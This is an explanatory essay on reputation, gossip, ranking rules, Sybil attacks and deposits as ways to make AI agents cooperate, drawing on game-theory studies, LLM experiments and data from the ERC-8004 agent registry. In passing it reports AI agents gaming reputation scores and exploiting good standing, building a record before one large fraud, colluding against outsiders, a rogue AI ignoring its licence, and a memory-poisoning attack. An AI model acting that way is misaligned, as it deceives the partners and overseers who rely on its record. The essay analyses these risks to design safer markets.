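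On the scale below, 0 is what agents earn if nobody cooperates and 1 is what they earn if everyone does. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which more successful models gradually replaced less successful ones. Tewolde and colleagues could not apply this simulation to the reputation games.

| Arrangement | Average result | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
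| Reputation, partners' own acts only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all these arrangements can support full cooperation, so the differences come from how the models played. Under the reputation arrangement, all the models except the two Gemini versions defected 50% to 100% of the time in the first round of the common-fund game and the traveller's dilemma, before anyone had a record. They then defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. A few early defections could therefore give many agents bad reputations.

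The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. An agent that cooperated to earn a good reputation could therefore expect worse treatment than a newcomer, which removes much of the reason to earn one. In the reputation condition, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of their explanations.

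The fuller record made matters slightly worse, even though an agent needs to know whom its partner refused in order to tell a justified refusal from cheating. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly, and note that people also tend to judge by simple rules. Later donors in Zhu and colleagues' experiment had much less to work out, because recipients had already judged the act in their messages.

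Mediation and contracts did better, but unlike reputation, they require a mediator that agents trust to follow its plan, or someone to make agents pay what they owe under a contract. This fits Salib's view that strangers who trade need more than reputation. Where no court or trusted third party is available, repetition looks more promising than reputation based on the results after selection, as long as partners can arrange to meet again.

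### Judging conduct in groups

Many joint projects involve more than two agents. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out which norms can sustain cooperation in groups of three. Each agent may pay 1 into a pool. Suppose the pool then doubles and all three share it equally, whether or not they paid. If everyone pays, each makes a profit of 1. If one holds back, it makes 4/3 and the other two make 1/3 each.

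Wei and colleagues searched 262,144 combinations of a norm and a strategy. When the pool of contributions doubled, 656 combinations were stable and supported cooperation. When it grew by only 10%, 128 remained. All 128 follow a rule they call "all good, help; one bad, halt", under which an agent contributes if both partners have good reputations but does not if exactly one has a bad reputation. The other judgements can vary, including how to treat a group with two bad partners. If one agent in a hundred is a cheat, an honest agent meets exactly one cheat in about 2% of its groups and two cheats in only 0.01%, so the way a norm treats the rarer case has hardly any effect.

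This rule stops the cheat from profiting, but it also deprives the honest third member of its share. Traders who can choose their partners would do better to exclude the cheat and keep trading.

In late 2025, Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether acts in such cases were acceptable. They called the acts X and Y to avoid loaded words, and ran each case 50 times. Given only a basic description of the game, both models approved of paying and disapproved of holding back in almost every situation, much like image scoring. After the researchers explained the principles of the leading eight, or said that the aim was to deter free riding, the models more often approved of holding back when both partners had bad reputations. They still seldom approved of it in the most important case, when only one partner had a bad reputation.

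By this standard, the models were too forgiving. A community that relied on them as judges would punish its members for refusing to support a cheat. But severity is also risky. Under 12 of the 128 stable combinations, if observers wrongly condemn far more often than they wrongly approve, almost everyone can get stuck with a bad reputation, because agents with bad reputations rarely meet enough good ones to recover. Some mistaken forgiveness then helps the population escape.

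### Learning to earn a good name

The language models in these experiments could draw on much human writing about reputation. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that starts with no idea what a good report means. It has to learn this from its own rewards, which is hard because the benefit of a gift comes back through other agents. For example, A gives to B, B reports on A, and much later D reads the report before deciding how much to give A.

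In their method, the learner models the other agents from public observations, then calculates how a small change would affect each step. Suppose A considers giving 0.1 more, which would lower its payoff by 0.1. If this would improve B's report by 0.09, raise A's reputation by 0.06 and lead D to give 0.05 more, A would gain 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. This is more than the 0.1 it gave up, so A should be more generous. The learner makes the same kind of calculation for its own reports about others, since these can also affect how much it receives.

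In the main test, one learner joined a conditional cooperator and an agent that never gave. The cooperator was more generous when its own reputation and its partner's were both good, so the learner needed to build a good reputation and praise the cooperator. The learner earned 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark. Standard learning methods, which only adjusted to the rewards they received, ended up giving almost nothing.

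When each pair met only once in each role, the learner's result fell to 79%. It still distinguished between partners when giving, but it sent the same report whatever the other agent had done. This suggests a weakness in gossip among strangers, since an agent's gifts reduce its own payoff, but it may gain little by reporting accurately on someone it won't meet again. Zhu and colleagues' language models reported fairly accurately anyway, perhaps because messages were free and the models had learned from people what gossip is for. A market that depends on reports would be safer if it rewarded accurate ones.

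Lin and colleagues also show that an agent can learn to manage its reputation without becoming trustworthy. In a prisoner's dilemma against two agents that used stern judging, their learner found that it could sometimes profit by exploiting partners in good standing. The other agents in these tests followed fixed rules, so the experiments show how a newcomer might adapt to an existing community but not how learners could form one. Lin and colleagues describe earlier work by Anastassacos and colleagues in which learning agents failed to develop cooperation unless some agents had fixed strategies or an internal reward was added.

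### Where the experiments conflict

With gossip, most of the models Zhu and colleagues tested gave more than 90% of the time, whereas reputation secured at most about a third of the possible gain in CoopEval. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Zhu and colleagues' agents read judgements in words, while CoopEval's agents read lists of past acts. Zhu and colleagues apparently had each model play with copies of itself, which probably share its idea of good conduct. CoopEval mixed six models, including GPT-4o, which sometimes acted at random to remain unpredictable. It also included harder games. Testing gossip among mixed models in CoopEval's harder games would help show which difference matters most.

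The two studies also differ on how future rewards affect cooperation. In Zhu and colleagues' game, the models generally gave more when future rewards counted for more, as theory predicts. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma with reputation, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely. Tewolde and colleagues call this counterintuitive, and it is a reason to doubt that their models fully understood the value of a reputation.

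Studies also conflict on how reasoning models treat strangers. Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models never gave without gossip, but in *SODE* (2026), reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time when they had no information about a partner's reputation, compared with 20% for instruction-tuned models. Both studies found reasoning models more responsive to reputation, so that result is more dependable than any claim about how generous these models are without reputation information.

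Models may also judge others by a more forgiving standard than they act on themselves. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely approved of withholding cooperation because of one bad partner, while the models in CoopEval almost always refused to cooperate with partners that had just defected. The models and games were different, so these results don't directly contradict each other. But this mismatch would be a problem in a market that used language models as both traders and judges, because the judges would lower traders' ratings for refusing to deal with cheats.

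### What the games leave out

Laboratory games simplify trade in ways that make reputation look both weaker and stronger than it might be. Most of them pair players at random, whereas real traders can look for partners with good reputations, which gives agents another reason to earn one. On the other hand, every gift in the donation game has the same cost and benefit, so an agent can't build a good reputation with small gifts and then cheat when more is at stake. Agents also keep the same identity throughout the game, and they play for points that no principal can take away.

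The judges in the theoretical models also have nothing to gain from the result and simply apply the community's norm. In a market, C might be A's competitor and could profit by calling a justified refusal a betrayal.

Finally, an agent's good name depends on how it treats other members of its group, and the games rarely include anyone outside the group. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can amount to collusion that harms everyone else. Suppose several sellers agree to keep their prices high. Under stern judging, a seller that kept to the agreement would have a good name among the others. A seller that offered customers a fair price would lose its good name, and so would any seller that kept dealing with it.

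## Combining the measures into a ranking

Hertling's AIs would sometimes have to choose between an honest partner and a generous one. To choose by score, they would need a measure of contribution (what an agent has done for its whole group) and a rule for weighing contribution against trustworthiness and peacefulness.

### Measuring contribution

The most direct measure adds up the benefit to everyone else. An agent that publishes a compression algorithm worth 0.05 to each of 1,000 others has contributed 50, while an agent that gives one partner an algorithm worth 8 has contributed 8. The sum should include only benefits the group would not otherwise have had. If someone else would have published an equally good algorithm a month later, the first agent contributed only a month's savings.

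These estimates are difficult, so online communities tend to count something easier. Expert question-and-answer sites may score members by how much they post or by how other members judge their answers, as Wilson and De Paoli (2019) explain in *On the ethical and political agency of online reputation systems*. Counting posts rewards quantity, while votes reward quality if the voters can recognise it. But votes give no credit for work that nobody notices, such as keeping a shared server running.

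Hertling doesn't say who decides what advances the species. A council could list worthwhile projects, recipients could rate what they received, or the group could add up everyone's resources. These methods can give different results. If an agent takes 10 from a poor agent and uses it to produce 15 for a rich one, total resources rise by 5, but the poor agent wouldn't rate that as a contribution. Any of the three methods could also leave out harm to outsiders.

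Wilson and De Paoli argue that the usual scoring systems carry over the values of a competitive market, in which reputation is a kind of capital that individuals accumulate and lose. They question whether this suits communities built on mutual support. They also point out that members can judge each other in public but often can't defend themselves. For example, an agent that spent a year on a failed vaccine would want a chance to explain why it had no results.

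### Competing to give

A selfish trader gains almost nothing from a partner's gifts to the group, but it might still favour contributors if their gifts are evidence that they will reciprocate. In the repeated donation game with a 90% chance of another round, a reciprocator could expect 20 and a permanent cheat got 3. If traders deal only with agents that have made a public gift of 5, the reciprocator still comes out 15 ahead, while the cheat loses 2 and would do better to stay away.

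Once contributors get better partners, agents have a reason to compete to give more, which biologists call competitive altruism. Suppose two agents want the same partnership, which is worth 10 to either of them, and the partner will choose whichever gives more to the group. The loser doesn't get its gift back. If both give at the same time, neither should be predictable, because the other could then give slightly more. In equilibrium, each picks an amount at random between 0 and 10. A gift of 4 wins four times in ten, so its average return is 4, the same as the amount given.

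The two agents together give an average of 10, so competition uses up everything they hoped to gain from the partnership. The group benefits, receiving 30 if each unit given is worth 3 to others. But agents that compete this way will choose gifts that the partner is sure to notice, which may be less useful than repairing the server.

### How the rule decides who comes first

Suppose a trader D can deal with one of three agents:

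| | Trustworthiness | Peacefulness | Contribution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| **B** | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| **C** | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

No agent matches or beats another on all three qualities, so D can't eliminate any of them without deciding how much each quality matters. Under strict priority, D compares trustworthiness first and uses the other scores only to break ties, which puts A first. A plain average puts C first. If D requires at least 0.7 for both trustworthiness and peacefulness, only B qualifies.

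Strict priority can give a small difference too much influence. If agent A has kept eight agreements, agent B has kept three, and neither has broken any, the Beta formula gives A a score of 0.9 and B a score of 0.8. A could therefore rank above B because it kept five more agreements, even if it is far more likely to attack. Exact ties are also rare, so peacefulness and contribution would seldom affect the ranking.

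With a plain average, C's contributions can make up for its broken promises. If D gains 10 from a trade when its partner delivers and loses 20 otherwise, it loses an average of 2 per trade with C. The average also depends on how each measure is scaled. Suppose each contribution score is a share of the largest contribution anyone has made, and a newcomer then makes one twice as large. The contribution scores of A, B and C all halve, and B overtakes C by 0.67 to 0.66, although neither has done anything new.

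A minimum trustworthiness avoids both problems but has to suit the trade. If D gains 10 when a trade succeeds and loses 20 when it fails, D breaks even at a trustworthiness of 2/3, so a minimum of 0.7 is reasonable. If D would lose only 5, it would break even at 1/3, and a minimum of 0.7 would exclude profitable partners.

A weighted average in which trustworthiness counts most fits Hertling's wording best. He calls trustworthiness the "first priority", peacefulness the second and contribution the third, but he also has each quality raise the value of a trade. Under strict priority, peacefulness would make no difference unless two partners were equally trustworthy. He also mentions no minimum. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, B scores 0.80, C 0.76 and A 0.68.

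Different weights can give a different winner, even if their order stays the same. If peacefulness and contribution have equal weights, C ranks first when trustworthiness has less than about 47% of the total weight, B ranks first between about 47% and 75%, and A ranks first above 75%.

D could avoid choosing weights by estimating what each quality is worth to it. Given how trustworthy each agent is, the trade that gains 10 or loses 20 is worth 7 with A, 4 with B and −2 with C. Suppose the added risk of attack reduces these values by an average of 5 for A and 1 for B or C. The totals are then 2, 3 and −3, so D should choose B. Contribution adds almost nothing to this calculation unless D cares about the group.

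### Judging others by one's own ethics

Scores like these assume that everyone agrees on what good conduct is. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a model for agents that may disagree. An agent starts with its desires and its beliefs about the situation, and works out which actions are possible and which would satisfy a desire. It then uses its values and moral rules to decide which actions are moral. Finally, it applies ethical principles that specify how to reconcile morality with what it wants and can do.

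The agent ranks its principles in strict order. In one example, a killer asks where his intended victim is hiding, and the agent can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. Its highest-ranked principle, the doctrine of double effect, sets conditions for acts with both good and bad effects. It rules out lying but allows the other two options. The next principle forbids anything that breaks a moral rule. Telling the truth would break the rule about preventing murder, so the agent refuses to answer. Strict priority works better here than it did for the three traders because an action either passes or fails each principle, so ties are common and the lower principles often determine the choice.

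An agent judges another agent's action by checking whether it would itself have considered that action right. In a test program, Robin Hood believes that only Paul is poor and concludes that he should give to Paul. Little John gives to Peter instead. If Robin Hood judges blindly, using only his own beliefs and ethics, he condemns Little John. In a partly informed judgement, he adopts Little John's belief that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and approves of the gift. In a fully informed judgement, he also adopts Little John's desires, values and principles, so he can check whether Little John followed his own ethics.

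The partly informed judgement seems the most useful for a trader, because it excuses an honest mistake about the facts but keeps the trader's own standards. The blind judgement in the program is too strict, since it would condemn Little John even for doing nothing. The fully informed judgement could be too lenient, because a thief who saw nothing wrong with theft would pass.

An agent can combine its judgements of another agent's acts into an overall image of that agent. *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l'éthique* (Cointe, 2017) computes this image by dividing the total weight of the acts that conformed to a set of moral rules by the total weight of all the acts judged. If Little John makes five gifts of weight 1 and commits one theft of weight 3, his image is 5/8, or about 0.63. The judging agent converts this number into a label and uses it to decide whether to trust him.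 Like any simple percentage, the image means little when few acts have been judged.

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2020), in *Ethics-Based Cooperation in Multi-agent Systems*, implement the whole sequence in agents that manage assets. The agents judge one another, form images of one another, and use the resulting trust to cooperate. The work is a proof of concept. Agents that choose partners for their ethics may still earn less than agents that choose them for profit.

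Different judges can also form different images from the same conduct. *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which Little John thinks it is wrong to steal from the poor, while Friar Tuck thinks all stealing is wrong, so Tuck would condemn Little John for robbing a rich man. Robin Hood and Little John form the Merry Men, and the Sheriff of Nottingham forms a band of soldiers to stop theft. A good Merry Man would have a poor image among the soldiers. A single ranking of contribution to the species would have to use one group's standards or the other's.

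### Whether reputation makes ethical conduct spread

If agents with good reputations do better, ethical behaviour might spread without anyone designing it. *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies* (Spronck and Berendsen, 2009) tested this in a simulated world of 900 cells, some containing food. The simulation started with 200 agents, each with a set of rules for when to wander, look for food, steal or share. Agents lost health every round and died when it ran out. A thief took 25 units of health from its victim, and an agent that shared gave away a quarter of its own health. Agents that lived long enough could have offspring, which inherited a mixture of their parents' rules with occasional random changes.

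Spronck and Berendsen compared agents with no memory, agents that remembered how others had treated them, and agents with public reputations. In the basic reputation setting, an agent was friendly if it had shared more often than it had stolen, and hostile if the reverse was true. In the other two, a single act of sharing made an agent friendly for life, or a single theft made it hostile for life. The figures are averages over 20 runs, and wandering makes up the rest:

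| | Looked for food | Stole | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory or reputation | 53.6% | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| Own memory only | 62.4% | 36.5% | 0.4% |
| Basic reputation | 62.3% | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| Friendly for life | 55.7% | 37.8% | 3.7% |
| Hostile for life | 70.3% | 20.0% | 0.2% |

Basic reputation had little more effect than private memory. A permanent bad name cut stealing by more than half because agents evolved rules for stealing from hostile agents, so thieves robbed one another and often died before they could reproduce. Sharing became noticeable only when one gift earned a permanent good name, and even then the amount varied widely between runs. Stealing remained common in that setting, perhaps because a friendly agent could steal without losing its good name.

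In this simulation, reputation was better at discouraging theft than at encouraging generosity. The results depend on details such as how much health a thief could take. For the reputation settings, Spronck and Berendsen counted only societies whose agents no longer relied on a built-in instinct to look for food, so the comparison with the first row may not be quite fair.

### Price, access and freedom of action

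In Hertling's guidelines, better partners get better terms, and agents with poor records can still deal on worse terms. If D expects to gain 3 from dealing with B and 2 from dealing with A, it can offer B a price up to 1 better than it offers A. C could still get a deal by paying D more than 3 extra or leaving a deposit.

A rank can also determine what an agent can access. Wilson and De Paoli note that some sites use scores to grant or remove privileges, and may show the scores only to administrators. Boissier and colleagues suggest that only agents that comply with a medical code of ethics might see certain patient data. Refusing access makes more sense here than charging a higher price, because paying more wouldn't make a careless agent safer.

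A third possibility is to use the rank to set how freely an agent may act. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for delegating tasks to AI agents and people. Under its system of "graduated authority", low-trust agents can only make transactions up to a limited value and must be overseen, while agents with strong reputations work with minimal intervention. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, the system immediately cancels its active permissions, including those it has passed on to other agents.

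A limit on transactions can keep the gain from any one fraud below the value of an agent's future dealings. Raising the limit increases the temptation to cheat but also makes those future dealings more valuable. An agent planning one large fraud would behave perfectly until then, so some checks should continue after the limits are lifted.

Under the approach proposed by Tomašev and colleagues, an agent with a good enough reputation score can get standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to undo. Reputation alone isn't enough where mistakes are serious, as in healthcare or critical infrastructure. There, an agent would get access only for the task at hand, with human approval where appropriate.

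Hertling's novel *The Last Firewall* also combines a peer-reputation system among AIs with formal control. In Fourmilab's summary, an institute licenses and supervises all AIs and requires them to follow incentives that keep their conduct in line with human values. The most powerful AIs are a thousand times more intelligent than humans, so their peers might notice misconduct that human supervisors would miss. One of the institute's main fears is a rogue AI that ignores the limits of its licence. Such an AI might not care about its rank either, unless it still needed something from other AIs.

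### Gaming the score

Any rule for combining scores gives agents something to exploit. If trustworthiness has strict priority, they have little reason to contribute. If the rule sets a minimum trustworthiness of 0.7, they have no reason to exceed it. With a plain average, they will improve whichever quality is easiest to raise. If it takes 1 unit of effort to raise contribution by 0.1 and 5 units to raise trustworthiness as much, they will give gifts and continue to break promises.

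An agent can also improve its record by choosing easy work, as Tomašev and colleagues warn. Suppose E completes 99% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while F completes 99.9% and 80%. If E accepts only easy tasks and F only hard ones, E's success rate is 99% and F's is 80%, although F is better at both kinds of task.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular skill, such as translating legal documents. They would also assess how an agent works, including how clearly it explains its reasoning and whether it follows safety procedures. With separate records for easy and hard tasks, D could see that F is better. D would still have to combine the credentials to choose a partner, but it could weight them to suit the task. Agents would then have no universal formula to exploit.

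A credential is only as reliable as its issuer. Tomašev and colleagues describe a form of sabotage in which a customer gives a competitor a valid task, then falsely reports that the competitor failed. Automatic penalties make this more damaging, because an honest agent could lose all its permissions over a few false reports before anyone investigates.

### Whether early winners stay ahead

A ranking can also preserve an early lead that an agent gained by luck. Suppose E and F both keep 90% of their agreements, and each makes one deal. There is an 18% chance that one keeps its agreement and the other breaks its own. The Beta formula then gives the lucky agent a score of 2/3 and the unlucky one 1/3. If every trader chooses the agent with the higher score from then on, the unlucky agent will almost certainly never get another deal.

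In a simulation by Hegde, Agarwal and Rao, in *Ethics, Prosperity and Society*, each agent had a fixed chance of giving rather than stealing when it had the opportunity, and most of the others heard what it did. Agents with good reputations received more cooperation in ordinary dealings. The agents that stole more were richer at first, but the more ethical ones overtook them after 54 to 165 rounds, depending on how strongly opinions changed. After 1,500 rounds the gap was still growing, although reputations had settled long before. A good reputation kept producing wealth, which is fair if the agent earned that reputation, but an agent that got it by luck would benefit just as much.

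Hegde and colleagues also found that it matters whether a society mainly rewards good acts or punishes bad ones. Suppose a theft lowers an agent's reputation by 0.05 and a gift raises it by 0.02. Ignoring the smaller effects of ordinary dealings, the agent's reputation rises only if it gives more than 5/7, or about 71%, of the time. A thief that reforms enough to give half the time would still see its reputation fall to the minimum, so it has little reason to reform. If a theft instead lowers reputation by 0.02 and a gift raises it by 0.05, an agent needs to give only about 29% of the time, and the same reform would raise the thief's reputation. But an agent that already gives 60% of the time would then have little reason to improve.

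Contribution is especially likely to favour established agents if the score is a lifetime total. An agent with 1,000 units can give away 10 and lose only 1% of its wealth, while an agent with 10 units would have to give away everything to match it. Scoring gifts as a share of wealth would reward the poorer agent's sacrifice, but the group would learn less about how much each agent is likely to provide. Letting old gifts count for less would give newer agents a chance to catch up. This fits Hertling's guidelines, under which past service counts only as a sign of what a partner may do next.

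Small trial deals would also keep one unlucky failure from permanently excluding an agent. If traders offered these deals only to newcomers, an agent with a bad record could try to get one by returning under a new name.

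## When an agent can shed or fake its reputation

An agent that can return under a new name loses little from a bad reputation. It can also invent other agents to praise it. Three results published between 2001 and 2005 show how well any reputation system can resist these tricks.

### Why newcomers pay dues

In a hypothetical market, agents can change their names for free. They meet a new partner each round and give to each other, so each earns 2, and there is a 90% chance of another round. Agent B withholds from its partner, earns 3, and returns under a new name. If the market treats newcomers as well as established members, B loses nothing and can do the same every round. Every other agent can too, so none has a reason to give.

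The market therefore has to make a new name worth less than an old one. Friedman and Resnick (2001) show in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that a lot of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. In this market, one round of dues would be enough, with the newcomer giving and its established partner withholding. B can still gain 1 by cheating, but it then loses 2.7 on average because it misses a gift of 3 in its first round under the new name. An honest newcomer loses 1 in its first round and can expect to gain 18 from later rounds.

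Dues are wasteful, because each gift an established agent withholds from an honest newcomer would have created a surplus of 2. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do significantly better. A returning cheat looks just like an honest newcomer, so any kindness to newcomers also benefits returning cheats. The lecture slides *Cheap Pseudonyms* point out that each player controls whether its history follows it.

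Charging for names wastes less, since somebody receives the fee. A fee of 1.11 would cancel B's gain from withholding one gift. But if B can save 25 by not filling a large order, the fee has to be about 28, which would keep most small traders out. Friedman and Resnick also consider free names that can't be replaced. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) says they show how to create such names with standard cryptography, though someone still has to make sure that nobody gets more than one.

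### Why false identities are hard to exclude

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities to gain influence or a good reputation. Douceur showed in 2002 that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

Agent A sees only messages, and agent B can send them under a thousand names. A could ask every identity to solve a puzzle that takes the weakest honest agent a minute, but if B has fifty times that agent's computing power, it can answer for fifty identities. A also has to test everyone at the same time, or B can use the same machines to pass one test after another. Asking other agents to vouch for a stranger doesn't solve the problem, because B's identities can vouch for each other.

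A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the agents are. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score.

B can defeat a symmetric function by copying the whole network. Suppose D has the highest score. B creates a false version of every agent and has them rate each other exactly as the real agents do. The false D has the same place in the copy as the real D has in the original, so the function must give them the same score. B then controls an agent that ties for the highest score without having served anyone.

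Some asymmetric functions are Sybil-proof. If A counts only trust that starts with A and passes through agents A has reason to trust, B's copied network gets no trust, because neither A nor those agents have rated it. EigenTrust similarly reserves some trust for peers its operators have vouched for. The disadvantage is that B no longer has a single score that everyone can use, and an honest agent with no connections looks the same as a fake one.

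### Whether a language-model agent has a lasting identity

A person who drops a pseudonym still has the same character, memory and body. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that agents built on language models lack even this continuity, and that reputation can't work for them.

An AI agent consists of a model, instructions, tools, stored memory and the code that connects them. Its owner can replace any of these overnight while customers still see the old rating. One name can also hide a team of agents that run on different models.

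An agent's character is also easy to change. Hu and colleagues cite research in which giving a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. In another study, therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times faster.

An agent may also retain no memory of being punished. A model's weights don't change after training, so anything the agent learns later is in its current context or an external database, and its owner can wipe both. Outsiders can also tamper with them. In one attack, researchers planted false memories with a 98% success rate just by sending the agent queries.

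Finally, agents are easy to copy. An owner can replace a disgraced agent with an identical one in seconds. A rival can imitate a well-regarded model by studying its answers, then modify the imitation and benefit from the resemblance. An agent can also build a good record in a few hours through thousands of tiny honest deals, then use it to commit one large fraud.

Reputation helps partners predict what an agent will do, and it gives the agent a reason to behave well. These features affect the two functions differently. Hu and colleagues are most convincing about prediction. A forgetting factor can cope with gradual drift, but if an owner secretly replaces the model, the old record may describe an agent that no longer exists.

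They are less convincing about the second, that an agent must experience a loss of reputation as harmful. They cite evidence that social exclusion activates a brain region involved in physical pain. But in evolutionary models of reciprocity, bad strategies die out even though the agents feel nothing. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, language models gave much more when others could gossip about them. And if an agent's bad score costs its owner money, the owner has a reason to repair or replace the agent.

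Hu and colleagues answer several objections, including that companies have no bodies either, yet reputation works for them. They reply that people stand behind a company: shareholders lose money, executives may face prosecution and employees may lose their jobs. This concedes much of the objection, because an agent with an owner could have a reputation on the same basis.

Another objection is that we can hold the operator responsible. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services. It works less well in long chains of delegation, where the person at the end may take the blame for something they barely understood or controlled, and it fails for agents that nobody answers for, such as abandoned programs that are still running. Hu and colleagues expect the market to move toward such agents and point to some that already control their own wallets. Much of their case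 against reputation depends on this forecast, but they don't estimate how common these agents will be.

Improved models may not solve the problem. Safer training may steady an agent's character, but it won't stop an owner from swapping the model or copying it. An agent that keeps learning might remember being punished, but its behaviour would also keep changing, so its record would predict less. People change too, but nobody can copy a person, run the copies in parallel or restore them to an earlier state.

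Hu and colleagues overstate the older results, however. They say that no reputation function for these agents can be Sybil-proof, but Cheng and Friedman's proof does not rule out asymmetric functions. They also say that cooperation collapses when agents can freely take new names, but Friedman and Resnick found that much of it survives, though newcomers are worse off.

### A public registry for AI agents

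ERC-8004 is a standard for recording AI agents and reviews of them on public blockchains. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and anyone can register an agent or post a review without permission. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May, along with the files these records linked to, the network fees and related payments.

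| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with reviews | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
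| Share of reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Reviewed agents left with no reviews after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% have no link to a file describing the agent. Even the small shares in the second row may be too high, because an agent can declare a service that isn't running.

The reviews are easy to manipulate because the registry accepts almost any number and its built-in summary takes a plain average. To move an agent with *n* reviews from an average of *m* to a target *t*, an attacker posts one review with the value

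(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. A single review of about −155,000 would bring that average down to 0.

Capping scores at 100 would prevent such extreme values but not manipulation. To raise the average of an agent's *n* existing reviews from *m* to *t*, an attacker would then need *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect reviews, rounded up. For an agent with four reviews averaging 80, four perfect reviews would raise the average to 90. The median agent on each chain needs only one, which costs less than six cents.

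The incentive to make this attack depends on how much business it brings in. On Base, the median agent had received about $0.70 in payments, which is 259 times the cost of a false review but still a small amount. The incentive would be far greater if agents handled large sums.

Few of the reviews show any sign of a real purchase. On each chain, at least 98.7% include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made the kind of transfer normally used for such purchases.

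To find Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's first funds came from and grouped reviewers who shared a source. A shared source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because a platform might fund wallets for many separate customers, and some platforms on Base do register agents in bulk and pass them on to others. But the largest groups also reused scores and labels across many agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

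Where some reviews remained after the removal, the flagged reviews had raised the median affected agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

ERC-8004 warns that an average of all reviews is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, and it requires anyone who requests a summary to choose which reviewers to count. A trader that counts only reviewers it trusts is using an asymmetric score. But a new trader has no way to choose reviewers, and the services that would rate them don't exist yet.

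The market has grown since the study ended. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 AI-agent identities by October 2026. The ERC-8004 figures suggest that such counts are a poor guide to the number of working agents.

### When abandoning a good name pays

Even an agent that has earned its reputation honestly may at some point gain more by exploiting it than by preserving it. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this choice in *Tempting the Agent*. In their model, reputation has two parts, a score and the amount of evidence behind it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Together they determine *v*, the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent. In the numerical examples, *v* is the square root of their product, so a perfect score with a quarter of the maximum evidence brings in half the maximum business.

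In each period, the agent can serve its customers and earn a fee *f* per unit of business. Or it can run off with a share *θ* of the business it is handling, pay to re-enter the market and start again with almost no reputation. The agent values next period's earnings at *β* times the same earnings now.

If reputation changes very slowly and serving customers well costs little, staying honest is worth *fv*/(1 − *β*). Running off brings in *θv* at once, plus the little that a new name can earn, minus the cost of re-entry. A better reputation increases both amounts, but it increases the temptation to leave whenever

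*θ* > *f*/(1 − *β*).

Gatta and colleagues use *f* = 0.06, *θ* = 0.7 and a re-entry cost of 0.05. At *β* = 0.9, each unit of business is worth 0.6 to an honest agent and 0.7 to a thief. The agent stays honest until its volume reaches about 0.45, then steals and leaves. The agents with the best records would therefore be the most dangerous to customers. At *β* = 0.95, each unit is worth 1.2 to an honest agent, which never gains by leaving.

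Making re-entry more expensive helps. If it costs 0.1 instead of 0.05, the agent stays honest up to a volume of about 0.95. But the higher cost deters only an agent that plans to return. An agent that could take the money and retire would avoid the cost, and at *β* = 0.9 it would gain by leaving at any volume.

An agent that can keep its old name after cheating may be an even greater danger. If each new report counts for a tenth of the score, an agent with a perfect record can steal from its customers, get the worst possible report, and still have a score of 0.9. It also keeps all its evidence, so it loses only about 5% of its business. Gatta and colleagues show that, if the value of future business is otherwise the same, agents have more reason to cheat when part of their reputation survives than when they must start again. A market that makes new names expensive must also ensure that serious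 misconduct ruins the reputation attached to an old name.

This theoretical model assumes a purely self-interested agent and leaves out unlucky reviews and dishonest reviewers. Gatta and colleagues haven't fitted it to data from a real market, so the volumes at which the agent leaves are only illustrations.

### Deposits

A deposit can keep an agent honest even if it has no reputation. In Gatta and colleagues' model, if the agent must put up 0.2 for each unit of business and loses it if it steals, theft yields 0.5 per unit instead of 0.7. If tying up the deposit costs 3% per period, honest service is worth 0.54 per unit, so the agent stays honest at any volume, even if it could retire.

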